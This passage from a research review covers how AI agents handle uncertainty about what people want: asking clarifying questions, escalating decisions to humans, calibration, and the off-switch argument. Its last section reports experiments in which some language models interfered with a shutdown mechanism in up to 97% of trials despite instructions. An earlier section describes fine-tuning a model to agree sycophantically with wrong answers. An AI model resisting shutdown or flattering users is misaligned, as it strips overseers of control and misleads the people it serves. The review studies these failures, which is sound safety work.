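Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to keep both goals under consideration in the same game. Their method, ACE, first learns which situations brought a reward in training. It then collects images from 50 levels with the coin in a new place, without receiving any reward there. Finally, it produces two reward functions that fit the training data but differ on the new images. One function rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could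 then choose the correct function by looking at one high-scoring image for each.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

The standard agent barely beat a program that gets the coin only when it happens to be in the way. Averaging the two reward functions helped, because the agent then had some reason to get the coin as well as to go right. But as the theory predicts, such an agent has no incentive to find out which function is correct. The success rate rose by a further six percentage points after a human made a single choice between the two functions and the agent trained on the changed levels using the chosen one, so the gain came from the choice and the extra practice together.

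This is the clearest case in these experiments of a person resolving an ambiguity that the training data could not. But ACE is a company's proprietary algorithm, which makes the result hard to check, and the test covers only one game and two hypotheses. The researchers decided when to consult the person, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent could recognise when it needed to ask. ACE also didn't assign a calibrated probability to either hypothesis.

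If developers know what might change, varying it during training is a simpler remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Reward uncertainty is most useful for changes that nobody thought to include in training.

### Learning when to ask without a belief about preferences

*The Oversight Game* trains an agent to defer without giving it any uncertainty about what people want. A fixed policy proposes an action at each step. A separate control layer decides whether to carry it out or ask the overseer, who simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or check its action. The overseer can replace the action or stop the agent only if the agent asks.

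Both players receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. In a grid world, these penalties were 50, 0.1 and 0.1. If we ignore later steps and assume that oversight would prevent an unsafe action, asking and overseeing are worthwhile when the probability of that action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The agent learns whether asking or not asking gives more reward in each square by trying both many times during training, rather than by calculating this probability from a belief about rewards.

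The fixed policy had learned its route before the researchers added lava to the map. The rate of safety violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. However, the control layer trained on the map with the lava and received the penalty whenever the agent entered the lava, so the result doesn't show that the agent would ask about a hazard it had never encountered.

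A second experiment used 144 simulated tasks in which a language model operates tools such as email or a smart lock, with 30 reserved for testing. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. It could therefore recognise risky steps in new tasks of the same kind, which the grid world did not require. But another language model played the overseer, and the researchers had specified in advance which steps were risky and how bad the harm would be. If they had labelled a dangerous step as safe, the reward would have trained the agent not to ask there.

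## Language-model agents: when they ask, hand over or carry on

In *The Oversight Game*, risky steps are labelled in advance, but language models sometimes stop to ask users questions without such labels. Whether this involves reward uncertainty depends on what the model is unsure about. An assistant told to "clear out the old reports" might be unsure whether it has found all of them. A better search would resolve that doubt, and the user may know no more about it than the assistant does. Or the assistant might be unsure whether the user wants the reports deleted or archived. Only this second doubt is about the objective, and nobody but the user can resolve it.

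Most research on language models' confidence concerns the first kind of doubt, because researchers can check answers against a key. Several studies from 2026 look at the second kind, or at how agents with either kind decide whether to ask, hand over or carry on.

### Working out whether a question is worth asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that treats a conversation as an assistance game. It keeps an explicit probability distribution over what the user might mean, written in ordinary language. When REVOIR answers ambiguous questions, each turn has four steps:

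1. A language model lists up to five interpretations of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The model drafts a response and rates, from 0 to 1, how well it would serve the user under each interpretation.
3. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it plays a user with each interpretation in turn, predicts the reply, updates the probabilities and rates the response it would then give.
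4. REVOIR asks the best question if the expected rating after the reply, minus the cost of the exchange, is higher than the expected rating of acting now.

In an invented example, an assistant considers three readings of "clear out the old reports" and scores them 10, 6 and 4, so their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Action | User wants drafts deleted (50%) | User wants everything archived (30%) | User wants everything deleted (20%) | Expected rating |
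|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Archive everything | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Delete everything | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Without asking, the assistant would delete the drafts. It could instead ask whether the user needs to keep a copy of everything. She has a 30% chance of saying yes, in which case archiving has a rating of 1. If she says no, the probability that she wants only the drafts deleted rises to 71%, and deleting them has an expected rating of 0.86. Asking therefore has an expected rating of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.90, before any penalty for asking, which is 0.24 more than deleting the drafts without asking.

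In the question-answering tests, the penalty for a message depends on its length. The user sets how many words she is willing to read and write each time. A message within the limit has no penalty, and one twice as long as the limit has a penalty of 1. If the assistant's limit is 100 words, a short question has no penalty and REVOIR asks it. A 130-word question that explains every option has a penalty of 0.3, which lowers the value of asking to 0.60, so REVOIR deletes the drafts without asking.

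Other systems keep asking until they are fairly sure what the user means. They don't use the ratings, so they would ask even if archiving suited all three kinds of user equally well.

REVOIR can also make the wrong decision if its probabilities are inaccurate. If it gave the first reading 90% and the others 6% and 4%, it would calculate the answer's value as 0.05 instead of 0.24. This is less than the penalty of 0.1 per question, so it would delete the drafts when it should have asked. The probabilities come from a language model's scores out of 10, and nothing in the procedure makes them match how often users mean each thing.

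### What happens when users can correct mistakes

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider users who can correct the assistant after it acts. In that case, REVOIR adds the value of a second attempt to the value of acting. As a shortcut, it sets the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely reading, which gives 50% in the example. If a correction always reveals the right action, acting now is worth 0.66 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.16 and asking first is worth 1.10, so the assistant deletes the drafts. Both figures exceed the top rating of 1 because the shortcut gives partial credit for a first attempt that the user rejects. Without that double counting, the two options would tie, and even a small penalty for asking would make acting better.

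This reasoning is fine for a wrong answer to a trivia question. But if the drafts can't be recovered, the correction comes too late and the comparison is again 0.66 against 0.90. The designer has to specify whether corrections are possible, because REVOIR doesn't determine this.

The first set of tests used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. The language model GPT-4o-mini played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for an assistant based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In these runs the user couldn't correct the answer.

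| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until one reading dominates | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Ask for the most information, minus cost | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Rephrase the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

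REVOIR did about as well as the prompted model with half as many questions, so at this size its advantage is mostly that it interrupts the user less. A vote among 20 samples from the prompted model scored higher than either, at 0.564, but used more than three times as much text as REVOIR did at its most text-heavy setting. With larger models, REVOIR's answers were also correct more often than the prompted models'.

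REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct answers. At the highest word limit, its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.57 to 3.85, but at the lowest limit the total rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24. Most other methods needed a higher total.

Letting a model reason for longer did not make it ask more questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini asked very few when its reasoning setting was above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the model spends the extra reasoning on improving its answer instead of checking whether it has understood the question.

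The second set of tests involved household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked around five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

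These are good results for an explicit distribution over what the user wants, but a language model played the user in both sets of tests. When nine people reviewed some of the question-answering conversations, they agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. They were more lenient, though, rejecting only eight of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected.

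The question-answering test also has a loophole, because its grader didn't mark answers down for length. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never had to ask what a question meant. It covered several readings in one answer, listing all the actors who had played Santa, and beat every method that asked questions. An assistant that deletes files can't do this, because it has to choose one reading.

### How sure a model has to be before it acts alone

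REVOIR asks questions but keeps control of the decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied when language models hand the whole decision to a person, which they call escalation. Let c be the cost of the person's time and w the cost of a mistake. If the model's probability of being right is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w, so the model should escalate when

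p < 1 − c/w

If a mistake is four times as bad as taking up the person's time, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

The researchers took their cases from records of human decisions. Models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic and which of two films a user would prefer. A prediction counted as right if it matched the record. The model had to choose between acting on its prediction and escalating, whether it was predicting a fact about the world, such as a hotel cancellation, or what somebody wants, such as a film rating.

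A model might escalate too rarely because it overestimates its own accuracy or because it gives little weight to mistakes. To separate the two explanations, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a simple rule was in each case, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column below inverts the formula to show how bad a mistake would have to be, relative to taking up the person's time, to justify this threshold.

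| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

Nobody had told the models how bad a mistake would be. The two smallest thresholds and two of the largest come from models that a developer might easily swap for one another, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are from the same family. A threshold over 100% means the fitted line never falls to 50%, so no level of accuracy would be enough.

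The researchers then left out the accuracy figure, so each model had to estimate its own accuracy, and they inferred that estimate from how often the model escalated. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. Inferring the estimates this way assumes that a model keeps the same threshold for escalating when the figure is missing, which may not be true.

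Telling the models how bad a mistake was compared with using a person's time helped, especially if they could reason before deciding. The next table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating when a mistake counted as four times as bad as using the person's time.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
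| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of a person's time. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model invented one and its score fell to about 84%. So the training taught it to calculate with a probability it was given, whereas the hard part of the off-switch argument is getting a trained network to produce that probability itself.

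### Uncertain models that rarely ask

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a small, easily checked uncertainty about what a person wants. The person sees a pattern made of four puzzle pieces and tells an AI system which pieces to place. Only the AI system sees the 24 available pieces, many of which look alike. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the system has to guess or ask.

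The researchers measured GPT-4.1's uncertainty in two ways. The first was the probability the model assigned to its choice as it wrote the answer, which averaged 97%, although only 53% of the choices were right. The second came from a separate prompt that asked the model to give a probability for every piece. It gave its chosen piece 55% on average, which nearly matched its accuracy.

But the second measure was still poor at distinguishing good choices from bad ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong placement, it gave higher confidence for the correct one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The first measure did about as well, even though its values were far too high.

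The model's uncertainty rose as the researchers made the instructions less specific. The error rate went from 0% to 77%, and the spread of the model's probabilities grew from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the spread barely changed. The model often shifted probability from the right piece to a similar one instead of dividing it between them, so it gave the wrong piece nearly as much probability as it had given the right one. This failure is more dangerous for deference, because nothing in the agent's uncertainty would prompt it to ask.

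The models seldom asked for clarification, even when they were uncertain. GPT-4.1 asked in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. There was some connection between uncertainty and asking. All three models held back from placing a piece more often when their probabilities were more spread out, and GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the AI system in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece. But flagging every placement with above-average uncertainty would catch only 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, and would also flag 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

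### Whether the person can tell

The off-switch argument also depends on the person's decision being informative. To test this, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task and asked whether they would accept each placement. Each group saw the same placements but received different information.

| What the group saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
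|---|---|---|
| The AI system's original message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus doubt expressed on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the puzzle board | 65% | 30% |

When people had only the original message, they accepted right and wrong placements equally often, so an agent that handed its decisions to them would gain nothing. Describing the chosen piece helped a lot and required no estimate of uncertainty.

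Expressing doubt helped more, but only when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to express it. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people became more suspicious of all placements, accepting slightly fewer wrong ones and far fewer correct ones than with the description alone. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities didn't separate right placements from wrong ones at all in this study, so the result shows what happens with a very poor signal. The participants were also judging recordings, and in a live task they could have asked questions and seen the replies.

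### Confidence over a long task

An agent that works through many steps has to notice a problem while someone can still act on it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for this and reports new experiments. It measures uncertainty about whether the agent will succeed, which can come from a hard task, a faulty tool or a misunderstanding of what the user wants.

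Good estimates for each step don't guarantee a good estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent is 95% confident of getting each of ten steps right, and that confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the errors are independent, it completes all ten steps without a mistake 60% of the time. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, it does so 95% of the time.

In one experiment, an agent based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 300 questions by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps per question. At each step, it estimated the chance that its final answer would be correct. These estimates averaged 49% at the first step, but the agent answered 66% of the questions correctly. In the 15 runs that reached the sixth step, its estimates at that step averaged about 45%, but only two of those runs ended in a correct answer.

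Much of this happens because easy questions end early. The agent finished 201 of the runs in three steps and got 77% of those right, so a run that was still going at step six was probably in trouble, but the agent didn't take this into account. An agent like this would ask for help too often at the start and too rarely once it was stuck.

Averaging over all steps hides the problem, because the early and late errors partly cancel. Lin and colleagues applied a standard correction that adjusts the stated probabilities to match the overall results. This cut the average calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence in the late steps almost unchanged. A formula that used only the number of steps taken so far had an error of 0.046, lower than that of the agent's uncorrected estimates, although with 300 questions the difference could be due to chance. The model dates from 2024,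 so newer models may behave differently.

Lin and colleagues argue that agents should estimate how much a particular intervention would improve the outcome, because even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure isn't enough to decide when to ask. Suppose two runs each have a 40% chance of failing. In one, the agent doesn't know which of two clients to write to, and asking the user would fix the problem. In the other, the agent may have already sent the email to the wrong client, so asking would do little. The estimated improvement is close to what Δ measures in the off-switch game.

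In some tests, robots carry on with a task even when their perception is uncertain. The model may produce a useful warning that never reaches the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions. In that case, better calibration wouldn't help, because the policy would still not receive the warning.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

REVOIR stores its distribution outside the language model, as a list of weighted interpretations. A network could also learn to represent a distribution internally. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in models trained to recommend flights.

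In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price. It then sees which flight the user preferred. The user gives each feature a fixed weight, and the model must infer these weights from the user's choices. Each weight has only five possible values, so a simple program can calculate the exact posterior and the best recommendation.

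The researchers trained one version of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. They trained another on the flights that users actually preferred, then compared the two versions in four increasingly demanding tests.

| Test | Trained on the program's recommendations | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same recommendation as the program | 84% | 69% |
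| Difference between the belief decoded from the network and the program's belief before the last round (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Responds correctly when researchers insert a different belief | 77% | 52% |
| Makes the same recommendation as the program if a formula uses the decoded belief | 86% | 78% |

The first test measures only behaviour, and chance would give 33%. For the second, the researchers trained a linear model to estimate the posterior from the network's internal activity. This showed that the activity contained information about the posterior, but not that the network used it.

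The third test addresses this. While the network was considering one user, the researchers mixed in the internal activity typical of another, such as someone who strongly prefers one kind of flight. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The version trained on the program's recommendations was right 77% of the time. The other version was close to the 50% expected by chance, even though it also contained a decodable belief. Inserting random activity had almost no effect, so the change came from the belief itself.

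In the fourth test, the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the program's own formula for choosing a flight. This barely improved on the first version's recommendations but raised the second version's score from 69% to 78%. The second version evidently encoded more information about the user than it used in its own recommendations.

Training on the right answers worked less well than training on a program's guesses. A likely reason is that in the early rounds, the user's choice depends on preferences she hasn't revealed yet, so the network can't infer the right answer from the evidence it has. The program's guess is the answer that evidence supports.

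Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the first version is still not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. It didn't always follow the inserted beliefs, and its recommendations were more decisive than the program's. The belief also wasn't stored in one place. Changing the network's activity at a single layer and word position had no effect, and to get one the researchers had to change eight layers across 33 word positions.

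The experiment is good evidence that training can give a language model usable beliefs about a person's preferences, but it doesn't test whether the model would use its uncertainty about those preferences to decide when to ask. The models couldn't ask the user anything, and they didn't need to account for uncertainty to make the best recommendation. A flight's value is a weighted sum of its features, so the average of each weight under the model's beliefs is enough.

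### Training that changes a model's confidence

Training a model to please people might damage its confidence estimates. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers suggested in the prompt. The model got +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting them and up to 0.5 more for sounding certain. Sahoo then measured its calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

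| Model | Calibration error | Error in the worst bin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.199 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.213 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 0.103 | 0.223 | 54.9% |

The calibration error rose by only 0.006, which is too little to call a collapse, as the paper's title does. If the training had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 38% of the time. After a standard correction, the model rewarded for agreeing had a lower error (0.042) than the original model (0.060), and the model trained on correct answers had the lowest (0.037).

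The experiment may have been too mild to show much. Before training, the model corrected the wrong suggestion in two of the three prompts that Sahoo checked, and the training was short. The final test questions also contained no suggested answers. A model that is well calibrated on such questions could still become overconfident when a user states an opinion, which is when an agent most needs to be able to disagree. It is plausible that sycophancy training damages calibration, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

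Other developers train models to report their confidence more accurately, and Lin and colleagues describe several approaches. R-tuning sorts training questions by whether the model can already answer them, then trains the model to say it is sure when answering those it gets right and unsure when answering the rest. Another approach rewards the model when people make good decisions after reading its hedged answers. For agents, some methods penalise confident mistakes in using tools. Others reward an agent for stopping when the task would have failed and penalise it for stopping when the task would have succeeded.

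All of these need some record of the right outcome, which is easy enough to get for factual questions and tool calls. If the record shows only whether the agent completed the task as written, the agent will learn to recognise tasks it can't do, but it may stay just as confident about tasks the user didn't want done.

### Models that don't stop

Some tests directly measure whether a model lets people stop it. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simple task, with a mechanism in place that could shut them down before they finished. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The rate varied widely between models and with the wording and position of the instruction.

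Such interference is a serious failure of control, but it neither confirms nor refutes the off-switch argument, which concerns an agent with a calibrated distribution over what people want. None of these models is known to have one. A model that resists shutdown may simply have learned to finish tasks, and one that complies may have learned to follow instructions about shutdown. In the second case, rewording the instruction could change the model's behaviour without changing any estimate it has of what the user wants. To test the argument, researchers would have to put a system with an explicit distribution, such as REVOIR, in a situation where stopping means abandoning a task it estimates to be valuable to the user. They would then vary the system's uncertainty and check whether it stops more readily when it is more uncertain.
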